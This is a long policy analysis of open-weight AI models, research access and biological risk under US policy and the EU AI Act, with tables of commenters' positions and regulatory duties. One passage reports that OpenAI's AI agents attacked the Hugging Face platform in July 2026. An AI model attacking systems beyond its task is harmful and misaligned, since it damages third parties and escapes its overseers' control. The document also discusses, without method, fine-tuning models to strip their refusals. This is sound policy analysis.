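The AI Policy and Governance Working Group described structured access as a way to use a model's components, for example through a cloud service, while limiting what users learn about its internal information. Such access would suit many tests of behaviour but would be of little use to interpretability researchers, who study that internal information. MIRI asked for access to the internals with this problem in mind.

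Hugging Face discussed two arrangements that go further. In a trusted research environment, researchers work with all of a model's components on an isolated virtual machine and cannot take them away. In a gated release, approved researchers download the weights and may have to sign an agreement not to pass them on.

Gated downloads give an approved researcher almost everything that publication would, but a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction. MIRI pointed to the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model. Keeping the model on an isolated machine is safer but more expensive. Hugging Face warned that this approach takes a lot of computing power, as well as staff to adapt the environment to each project.

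**Interpretability research** could mostly go ahead under either arrangement, though with fewer people taking part than if the weights were public.

Most **independent testing** is also technically possible without open weights. A better API could supply the raw scores needed to study memorisation, and a research environment with known hardware could support measurements of energy use. Keeping the testing independent is harder, since a developer that chooses its own testers can turn away its critics. Hugging Face itself suggested letting an independent organisation decide who gets access, which would partly solve this problem.

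Public Knowledge objected that closed developers did not have to give anyone access. Garcia and colleagues called openness the only source of publicly accountable transparency "in the current regulatory environment". That qualification matters because the Johns Hopkins reply works only if developers are willing to give testers access or the law compels them to. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted rules that would oblige developers to share certain information with those who test their models. The case for public weights as a means of testing is fairly good without such rules, but strong enough rules would remove much of it.

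Research on safeguards is harder to do under restricted access, because vetting reduces the number and variety of people who try to break a safeguard. Open models are also useful for cheap early experiments, since researchers can develop a method on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

That last argument is limited because a model that is already public, such as Llama 2, is often good enough for early experiments. Hugging Face argued that evaluators need open models "substantially similar" to those in commercial products. This is reasonable if results from weaker models don't carry over, but someone would have to show that for the research in question. For research on biological capabilities, a model strong enough to make the work realistic may also be dangerous to release.

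Hugging Face and MIRI, though in different camps, both cited safeguard research on "self-destructing" models, which developers train to be unusually hard to fine-tune for specified harmful tasks. MIRI thought future versions might make it safe to release a model that lacked dangerous abilities to begin with, but they would not help with a model that already had them. This research is most valuable to people who want to publish weights, since a developer that keeps its weights private can refuse to fine-tune the model for a suspicious customer.

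**Defensive biology** seems the easiest of the four to support through controlled access. The likely users are vaccine developers, public health laboratories and companies that make DNA, and most belong to institutions that someone can check. Vetting might still exclude small laboratories or researchers in poorer countries. Broad access was one of Hugging Face's main concerns, but none of the six commenters made this argument for biosecurity or named a defensive project that had needed public weights.

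Structured access was also largely a proposal in 2024, whereas researchers could already download open weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which favoured structured access, asked the government to run voluntary pilots but warned that they could be slow. It also saw unsettled questions about privacy, intellectual property, legal liability and who would pay.

Controlled access also would not keep a capability out of circulation permanently. GPT-3.5 appeared in March 2022, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model of similar ability, appeared in December 2023. From this one comparison, MIRI estimated, "naively" in its own word, that open models trailed by about two years. If that was roughly right, keeping one company's weights private would mainly give others time to improve defences, as OpenAI proposed.

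### Who has to prove what

The commenters proposed different policies because they disagreed about what to do while the evidence was poor. MIRI thought developers should publish weights only if they could be confident that doing so would not cause significant harm. Garcia and colleagues thought the government should act on clear evidence that open models add to a risk. Two small experiments that found no significant effect met neither standard. A powerful new model would therefore stay closed under MIRI's rule until someone had shown it to be safe, but could be released under Public Knowledge's rule until someone had shown that it added to the danger.

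The other commenters took positions in between. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group generally favoured openness but proposed "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk. It wanted to involve a small group of specialists and authorised bodies in decisions about CBRN risks, because the details are sensitive, and a wide range of people in decisions about bias and effects on society. People who understand biological risk would then make the decisions about it, but outsiders would find it harder to check their reasoning.

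Public Knowledge proposed using liability law. Developers of open models could have them tested and certified before release, and in return would face the lenient rules that apply to ordinary software. Those who skipped certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harm, even if they had not been careless. This would give developers a reason to test, but it would do little against a catastrophe that cost more than they could pay.

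| Commenter | Research claim | View of biological risk | Policy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Some tests need the weights, and open models make new tests cheaper | Mentions biosecurity once, in passing | Better evaluations, voluntary reporting and documentation |
| Garcia and colleagues (Public Knowledge) | Outsiders can investigate and audit open models | Does not discuss it | Certification in return for lighter liability |
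| AI Policy and Governance Working Group | More people can probe models and find risks | Lists CBRN misuse as an identified risk | Pilots of staged and structured access, with a preference for openness |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Openness helps testing, but closed systems could admit testers | Serious enough to plan for now | Narrow export controls, ready for use if needed |
| OpenAI | Open weights help academics study models' internals | Low for GPT-4, uncertain for later models | Risk tests for the costliest models and stronger outside defences |
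| MIRI | Outside research favours openness for current models | Among the most severe near-term risks | Release only when confident of safety, with limited access to internals for researchers |

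## The NTIA's test for future restrictions and US policy since 2024

In July 2024 the NTIA found that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights or permanently ruling out restrictions, so it had to explain what would justify restrictions later. It considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or even subsidising openness. It chose monitoring, partly because a ban would stop much of the research that could show how dangerous the models are.

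The agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the models' risks. Federal bodies have since built some of what it proposed, mostly covering cyberattacks and closed models.

### Three steps before a restriction

Under the plan, agencies would collect evidence by testing models, paying for outside research and keeping a separate file on each risk, including unlikely ones. Each file would list one or more indicators of the risk, a threshold for each indicator, and the responses the government could choose from once an indicator crosses its threshold. Some indicators would be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, and others social, such as how easily people can buy a material that becomes dangerous in combination with AI.

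The NTIA wanted the government to study specifically whether models increase biological risks. It also wanted public funding for outside research, such as interpretability work, on reducing the risks of open models, and access for independent researchers to certain closed models. The plan therefore includes general safety and safeguard research as sources of evidence, but its three steps do not mention research that uses AI to detect or counter biological threats.

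Before agencies can evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with their thresholds, they have to decide which models to watch. The NTIA did not want them to choose by size alone. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests, but only Llama 2 70B is large enough to meet the executive order's definition. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The agency listed ten factors to consider, including how hard the training data would be to reproduce, how many people use the model, and whether it processes genetic data.

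The third step is to act, and the NTIA's main condition for acting is that "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". If they do, the government could forbid a developer from distributing a model in any form, or limit public use to a hosted service. It could also require a licence before release, or set guidelines for structured access that specify who may use which capabilities. Other responses, such as restricting physical materials or access to CBRN datasets, would not restrict the weights.

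The report does not define "substantially," and an earlier passage requires only that the risks "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits. Under either wording, the weights stay public if risks and benefits look about equal. This puts the burden of proof on the government, as Public Knowledge had wanted, whereas MIRI would have put it on the developer.

The rule also requires a comparison that nobody knew how to make. An agency would have to weigh a small chance of a deadly attack against, for example, several years of interpretability research, and the marginal-risk method the NTIA had borrowed has no common scale for the two. If an agency cannot estimate the benefits, the rule allows it to leave them out, which makes a restriction easier to justify, or to demand overwhelming evidence of risk as a precaution, which makes a restriction nearly impossible to justify.

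### The policymaking runway

A restriction on weights works only if it comes before their release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The government therefore needs advance warning, which the NTIA proposed to get from closed models. If a leading closed model can do something dangerous, open-weight models will probably be able to do it later. The agency called the time in between the "policymaking runway". During that time, the government would test the closed model, judge the risk and, if necessary, restrict open-weight models that were about to gain the same capability.

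In 2024, MIRI roughly estimated that open-weight models were about two years behind closed ones. Mozilla, which advocates open models, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September 2026, close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). These figures describe general abilities and may not hold for biology. The NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the final report. If an agency began a similar inquiry on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, and the gap was four months, an open-weight model would have the same ability about five months before the agency finished.

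The runway also depends on closed models being ahead. That was true of language models in 2024, but Evo's developers published the weights of their DNA model in the same month they released it, so nobody could have tested a closed version first. If developers immediately publish a new kind of biological design tool, there may be no runway, and the government would have to rely on other warnings. The NTIA said that closed models should not be the only leading indicator, but its examples of others mostly concern how quickly open models are catching up with closed ones.

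A US restriction would also do little about models from other countries. The NTIA acknowledged that the restriction's effect would depend in significant part on whether other governments adopted similar rules.

### The weapon matrix

An appendix to the report works through one example risk, in which foundation models increase the number of people who could make a weapon, and so the chance that someone inside the United States makes and uses one. The grid's two indicators are how much training a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help and how hard the materials are to get. The cells below give the responses an agency could consider.

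| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
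| Specialist supplier, light legal burden | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting particular physical materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on using certain kinds of data, such as biological data, to train closed models through an API.

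In the NTIA's example, a person with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon, with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The NTIA says the government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the model helps only people with a specialised doctorate and the supplier is the same, the only response the NTIA lists is to restrict the materials. It does not explain the difference. Presumably few people have such a doctorate, and those who do need less help from a model, so restricting models would achieve less.

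A lot therefore depends on whether a model enables people with a master's degree to make a weapon, or only those with a doctorate. The experiments available in 2024 could not have settled that, because no participant tried to make anything.

Some cells in the grid are hard to explain. In the master's-degree example, an agency could restrict models, the harshest measure listed, but could not choose the milder controls on fine-tuning. The NTIA presented the grid as a template to show how a decision might work, not to recommend particular thresholds, and left the real versions to experts on each risk.

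A bigger problem is that the grid does not measure the marginal risk of open weights. It records whom AI enables to make a weapon, and its first response applies to both open-weight and closed models. Evaluators are supposed to consider what assistance a model adds, but an open model and a closed one that give the same help fall in the same cell, even if publishing the weights added little.

It also leaves out research benefits, although the main text says that agencies should fully consider benefits when they set thresholds. An open-weight model that hundreds of safety researchers use would get the same responses as one that nobody studies if both gave an attacker the same help.

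Benefits could matter when an agency chooses between the responses in a cell. In the NTIA's example, restricting materials would let AI researchers keep their models, so the agency would have a reason to try that first. The NTIA leans toward this approach for biology. Its *FACT SHEET* (2024) gives restricting materials as an example of how the government might address biological risk without restricting the weights. This would spare AI safety research but could hinder defensive biology, because people who develop vaccines or diagnostic tests may need the same materials. To compare that harm with the harm that restricting weights would do to AI safety research, an agency would need to record the two separately, and the template includes neither.

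The scenario also leaves out the risk most particular to biological design tools, that skilled scientists create new and more potent weapons.

### Guidance for developers and a rule for closed weights

The US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its first draft of advice for developers in July 2024, the same month as the NTIA's report. Its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1, sets out voluntary guidelines.

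The draft recommends that developers compare a model's risk with that of the tools an attacker already has. They should test what attackers could do with each level of access, up to having the weights, and consider testing the model without its safeguards. They should also leave a margin of safety, because attackers will keep finding new methods after release. Before publishing weights, a developer might offer the model through an API for a while to see how people use it. The draft warns that once weights are widely available, the options for undoing a release are "severely limited".

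It notes that some protections against misuse reduce researchers' access. It recommends that developers promise not to sue or block outside safety researchers who act in good faith, and that they consider giving vetted researchers versions of their models with fewer safeguards. Several comments to the NTIA had proposed this kind of structured access, though developers could ignore the advice.

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft added a long appendix on chemical and biological misuse and changes to make the guidelines more useful to open-model developers. One suggested safeguard is to filter biological sequence data out of the training data. But the guidelines do not cover smaller, specialised models, including many biological design tools. They also let each developer decide how to balance risks and benefits,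 so they contain no official judgement on whether research benefits justify a given biological risk.

The institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA's inquiry. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft also cited an act of Congress and a presidential memorandum, so it did not depend on the order alone, and it was still an active project in August 2025, according to an update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. The order had also set in motion the National Academies' study of AI in the life sciences, which came out in 2025 and, unlike the NTIA's inquiry, had a biological remit.

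In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the Biden administration's last rule on model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It exempted weights that anyone can download, according to *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

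The NTIA had named export-control law as one possible basis for restricting open weights. Six months later, the government issued a rule under that law that controlled exports of model weights but exempted open weights. A company that might have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a foreign customer could have published the same weights online without one. Such a rule could help keep unpublished models from foreign users, but it could not reduce the misuse of models that are already public. The rule's official summary cites national security and foreign policy, and mentions neither research access nor biological risk.

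Companies were to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a formal rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

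### Openness as a national aim

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models. A Chinese-language article in The Business Times (2026) reports that the plan cited research and competition as reasons and left the decision to publish essentially to developers. The plan also called for leading American open models built on American values, and said open models might become a global standard in academic research.

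Research access was therefore a stated reason for the policy. But the claim is about academic research in general, which is much broader than using open weights to build safeguards or detect pathogens. And if the developer decides whether to release the weights, the NTIA's comparison of marginal risks and benefits has no obvious role in the decision.

By 2026 the administration wanted to review some models before release, mainly because they could be used in cyberattacks. On 2 June President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The developer of a model above a certain threshold, called a "covered frontier model", can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does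 not authorise compulsory licensing.

The order is close in form to what the NTIA had proposed, with an indicator, a threshold and a response. It also includes structured access for defenders, as developers and the government are to choose partners who will get a model early and use it to protect critical infrastructure. But the indicator is cyber ability, and the order mentions neither biological risk nor open weights. It does not provide similar early access for vaccine developers or public health laboratories.

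The White House went through the resulting framework with AI companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*. People briefed on the framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Officials told companies they might add open models later, according to Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

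The White House gave no reason for leaving open models out, but Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* (2026) suggested two. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, which would make a safety review rather pointless, and the exemption might encourage American companies to compete with China's cheap open models. The first reason is a good argument against reviewing an open model's safeguards but a poor one against testing what the model can do without them. Testing before release matters more for open weights because they can't be restricted afterward.

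Two events that summer illustrate the trade-off. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models on national security grounds, and access resumed in July, according to the Business Times. The government could not have suspended access to weights that people had already downloaded. In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. When the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safety restrictions stopped it from examining the malicious code. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own servers.

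That is a concrete defensive use of open weights. None of the six comments to the NTIA examined earlier gave one for biology. A laboratory could face a similar problem if a closed model refused its legitimate questions about a pathogen. But the Hugging Face case involved software, and vetted access to a less restricted closed model might have worked as well if the company could have got it in time.

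### Chinese models and the debate in late 2026

By November the main federal concern about open weights was American companies' use of Chinese models. Reuters reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose this use but had stopped short of restricting the Chinese developers (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Straits Times, 2026). On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on these models. Its five findings concern how widely Americans use the models, their low cost, their reliance on abilities taken from American models, Chinese state strategy, and security risks that ordinary tests may miss. None of the findings, as the report states them, mentions biology or research access.

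The committee's first group of recommendations is aimed at building an American alternative. A competitive American open-weight model would reduce dependence on China and might be more useful to researchers than an older one. It would not lower the biological risk of publishing weights, and could raise that risk if the model were more capable than those already available.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes that month's disputes in Congress, which were largely about sales of AI chips to China. One representative was also revising a frontier AI bill to expand reporting of safety incidents. Democrats had just won both chambers, so priorities may change when the new Congress meets in January 2027. No federal restriction on publishing model weights appears to have been in force at the start of December 2026.

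### What became of the monitoring

Part of the monitoring the NTIA wanted exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The NTIA's runway depends on such tests of leading closed models for early warning. But developers can decline to take part, and test results can guide policy only if someone has decided which results would be too dangerous.

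CAISI has also tested at least one open-weight model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 17 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI published on 23 July, covers its joint work with the UK's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

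This is the kind of comparison the NTIA asked for, but it covers only cyberattacks. It measures a gap in scores, not in time. To estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, CAISI would have to find out when closed models first scored 32.2% on the same tests, and repeat the comparison for later open models. The cyberattack result also cannot be used to judge biological risk, since a model may be weak at writing exploits and still know a great deal of virology.

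In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it developed under a partnership with CAISI, which had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale tried it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. They usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. DualChem could provide an indicator for a chemical risk file, although a model's answers alone don't show how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

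The government now has testers, some access to closed models and a few measurements. It does not appear to have published the rest of the NTIA's plan, a set of risk files with thresholds, planned responses and a record of benefits. The cyber threshold in the June 2026 order is the closest equivalent, but the process behind it is classified and the framework built on it excludes open models. An agency might have a secret equivalent for biology, and the NTIA recommended deferring to agencies that already monitor particular risks by their own methods. But outside researchers cannot tell what result would lead the government to restrict an open-weight model, or whether anyone would first assess the harm to their research.

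## How the EU's AI Act treats open models, research and biological risk

The NTIA wanted federal agencies to set thresholds for acting against open weights, but did not set any itself. The European Union wrote a threshold into law in the same month, July 2024, when its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) appeared in the Official Journal. The Act exempts companies that publish open general-purpose models from some of its duties, unless a model has "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

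### Openness as a benefit in one recital and a risk in another

The AI Act, like other EU laws, begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the binding articles. According to recital 102, open software and data, including models, "can contribute to research and innovation in the market" and to economic growth. The recital also treats a model as highly transparent if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under recital 103, models that people have to pay for do not receive the Act's favourable treatment of open models. Under recital 104, openness alone is not a reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from the Act's obligations.

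Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" have identified, including CBRN risks such as the ways AI could lower the barriers to developing a weapon. It also lists release strategies and the possibility of removing safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk. Publishing the weights therefore counts in a model's favour under recital 102 but against it under recital 110, and no recital explains how to compare the two.

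Recital 102 refers to research in terms that could cover almost any kind, and it mentions neither AI safety research nor defensive biology. In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, open-source developers had argued more specifically to EU lawmakers that direct access to models and data supports research on AI's bias, safety, environmental and security problems.

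The lobbying over the exemption was partly about commerce. *AI Act and Open Source*, a record of the debate by Open Future, which campaigns for openness, includes a letter to Parliament's negotiators from Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI and others. The signatories wanted the exemption to cover general-purpose systems unless someone used them commercially or in high-risk settings. The final Act has a commercial condition, but its other condition concerns systemic risk. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) described the December 2023 compromise as a mix of Parliament's text and that of the Council, which represents the member states.

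### Which models the rules reach

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will enforce this part of the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

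The Commission had proposed a different figure in its public consultation. It changed the figure because it decided that some of its reference examples, which universities and nonprofits had trained only for research, were not typical of the models the law should cover. Many academic models therefore fall entirely outside the rules.

Most biological design tools probably fall outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The rules cover models that can generate language, images or video, and a model that generates only DNA or protein sequences does not meet that test. The Commission's examples of models outside the rules include one that took 10^24 operations to train but can only model weather or physical systems. The DNA model Evo looks similar. The US executive order of 2023 took nearly the opposite approach and set a stricter reporting threshold for biological models than for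 other models.

The Commission allows for exceptions, so these rules could still cover a biological model that proved capable of a wide range of tasks. Otherwise, they place no duties on a laboratory that publishes a tool for vaccine design or a company that publishes a tool capable of designing a dangerous virus.

To count as open source, a general-purpose model needs a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The guidelines disqualify licences that:

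- allow only research or non-commercial use;
- forbid people to pass the model on;
- require an extra licence above a certain number of users.

The provider may verify its users' identities and prohibit uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate unfairly. A licence could ban work on biological weapons, though such a ban would do little to stop someone already willing to break the law.

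These conditions fit poorly with the research rationale. A gated release, which gives the weights only to approved researchers, would reduce the risk of misuse and still support a lot of research, but it would not qualify for the exemption. The exemption therefore favours full publication, although it is unlikely to decide how a company releases a model because it only removes some paperwork.

Critics have also found the commercial conditions hard to follow. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) objected that companies could lose a related exemption for AI products other than general-purpose models if they sold technical support or showed targeted advertisements. The Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed this complaint for general-purpose models. A company may sell optional support or premium versions if the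 model itself remains free and open, but it may not offer the model only on its own ad-funded website.

### An open model below the threshold

A common estimate of training computation multiplies the number of parameters $N$ by the number of tokens $D$ (the pieces of text in the training data) and by six:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Suppose a company trains a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is enough for the model to count as general-purpose but below the threshold for systemic risk. The company publishes the weights under a qualifying licence.

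The provider of an exempt open model doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data. The summary may help outside researchers a little, but it doesn't replace the data.

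The company has no duty under these rules to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But the Commission would first have to learn about the model's capabilities or impact, and by then the weights might already be public.

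Under the guidelines, people who modify a model, such as by fine-tuning it to remove its refusals, generally become providers themselves only if they use more than a third of the original training computation (for this model, about 2.1 × 10^24 operations). Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. For example, the MIT experiment that made Llama 2 answer virology questions cost roughly a thirty-thousandth of the estimated cost of training the Llama 2 series.

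This helps safeguard research, since a university group can break and repair a model's protections without taking on a provider's duties. It also exempts someone who publishes a version with the refusals removed. The Commission chose the one-third rule because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. That threshold seems too high for biological misuse, because far less fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training.

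### An open model above the threshold

If the company instead trains a model with 400 billion parameters on the same data, training takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The company can calculate this before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing it will cross the threshold. Recital 112 says early notice is especially important for models planned for open release, because the rules are harder to enforce after release.

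| Duty | Open model below 10^25 | Open model above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for regulators and businesses | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |
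| Cybersecurity for the model | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the European Commission has not designated the smaller model and that the larger one has not avoided classification. A provider can try to avoid classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The US executive order took a similar view.

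The first argument could matter a lot for open weights because the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" can change, and the Commission expects it to rise. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, a provider might be able to show that its open model is no longer at the frontier, even though it contains as much knowledge about pathogens as a frontier model did shortly before. Releasing such a model adds little risk if equally capable weights are already public, but if the better models are all closed, it would give attackers something new. The provider carries the burden of proof, and the Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change.

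### What the Code of Practice asks about biological weapons

The Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents among four risks that every company signing the safety chapter has to assess. This risk includes making weapons accessible to more people and making them more harmful. Making them more harmful covers skilled scientists who use AI to create a worse weapon, a case that the NTIA's weapon matrix left out.

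A company that follows the Code would assess the 400-billion-parameter model in roughly this order:

1. Describe scenarios in which the model contributes to a CBRN attack or accident.
2. Test the model with state-of-the-art methods, which might include experiments that measure uplift in people.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Compare the results with risk tiers that the company has defined in advance, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or someone gets round the safeguards.
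5. Release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

The outcome depends partly on how the company plans to release the model. The Code lists "release and distribution strategies" and vulnerability to the removal of safeguards as possible sources of risk. Safeguards have to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, to a degree that suits the release. If tests show that the model would substantially help a novice once its refusals are removed, a company that keeps the weights could monitor requests and block suspicious users, which might make the risk acceptable. A company that plans to publish the weights has fewer options, such as filtering the training data, delaying publication, or deciding not to publish.

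None of the five steps involves weighing the benefits of release. An unacceptable biological risk would remain unacceptable however many safety researchers wanted the weights. Under the NTIA's rule, by contrast, research benefits could change the decision. Under the Code, companies may consider benefits when they set their tiers but don't have to, and precaution is appropriate where the science is incomplete.

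The Code does use marginal reasoning in two other places. It does not require a company to protect a model's weights from theft if the weights of a more capable model are already public, since thieves could download those instead. A company can also skip some external evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model that has already passed the Code's process or was on the market before the Code. A company that publishes weights would struggle to use this second exemption with a closed model as its reference, because publication creates new ways to misuse the model.

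The only mention of biology research is in a recital on innovation, where Samwald and colleagues encourage companies to develop safeguards that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". This is difficult to do. Li and colleagues' unlearning method, for example, damaged models' knowledge of ordinary virology. The recital is about keeping models useful for medicine and contains no claim that publishing weights helps anyone detect or counter a biological threat.

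### Access for evaluators without public weights

The Code partly addresses Public Knowledge's objection that closed developers did not have to give anyone access. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought (the reasoning the model writes before it answers).

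The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the Code's appendices on outside evaluation in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company must also have qualified outside evaluators assess each model for systemic risk before release, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators' access can include the activations and gradients that much interpretability research needs.

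Companies that sign the Code also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who act responsibly, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The US guidelines of January 2025 recommend similar promises, but no law backs them. The Code is also voluntary, but a provider that declines to sign still has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

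All this weakens the argument that independent testing needs public weights. It does less to weaken the argument that other research needs them, because the access is for assessing systemic risk. A group that wants to study how a model represents grammar, for example, has no claim to it. The company also writes the selection criteria, though it has to publish them, and people who want to try to break a safeguard still have to apply.

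The Code lists open weights here as one acceptable way to give evaluators access, alongside an API, the company's own hardware and work on its premises. This is the nearest the Code comes to treating publication as a benefit to research. But the company can publish the weights only after judging the risks acceptable, so the access that publication gives evaluators does not count towards that judgement.

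### What the EU assumed and what it measured

The EU's rules assume, among other things, that the amount of computation used to train a model indicates how capable it is. The European Commission calls computation an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable measure at present, because providers can estimate it easily. Experts convened by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, advised on how to categorise models. The guidelines' calculations of training computation help show where to draw a line between models, but they do not measure what the models can do in biology.

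Another assumption is that powerful models could help people make biological weapons. The Commission's press release on the Code, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gave lower barriers to chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. Recital 110 of the Act relies on what international bodies had already identified. Neither the guidelines nor the Code reports an EU experiment on whether open weights increase this risk, or an estimate of how much research open weights make possible. The Code leaves companies and their evaluators to test each model.

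That is a defensible way to write a law about technology that changes quickly, and it produces evidence about the model before release. But the company judges its own results against tiers it has set. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the burden of proof could also object that, below the threshold, the Act does not require a developer to show that publishing the weights is safe, however much information about pathogens the model can provide. The EU's answer is that the Commission can designate individual models and change the threshold as technology improves. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly small models become dangerous and whether anyone tests them.

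Open-source developers can reasonably object that duties lasting for a model's whole lifetime may be harder for them to meet than for closed developers, because they have little control over a model once they publish its weights. The Code makes some allowance for this by suggesting that companies watch public forums, social media and software repositories for signs of misuse, which they can do without controlling the model.

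### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, ask providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. As of the start of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a penalty or recall involving an open-weight model.

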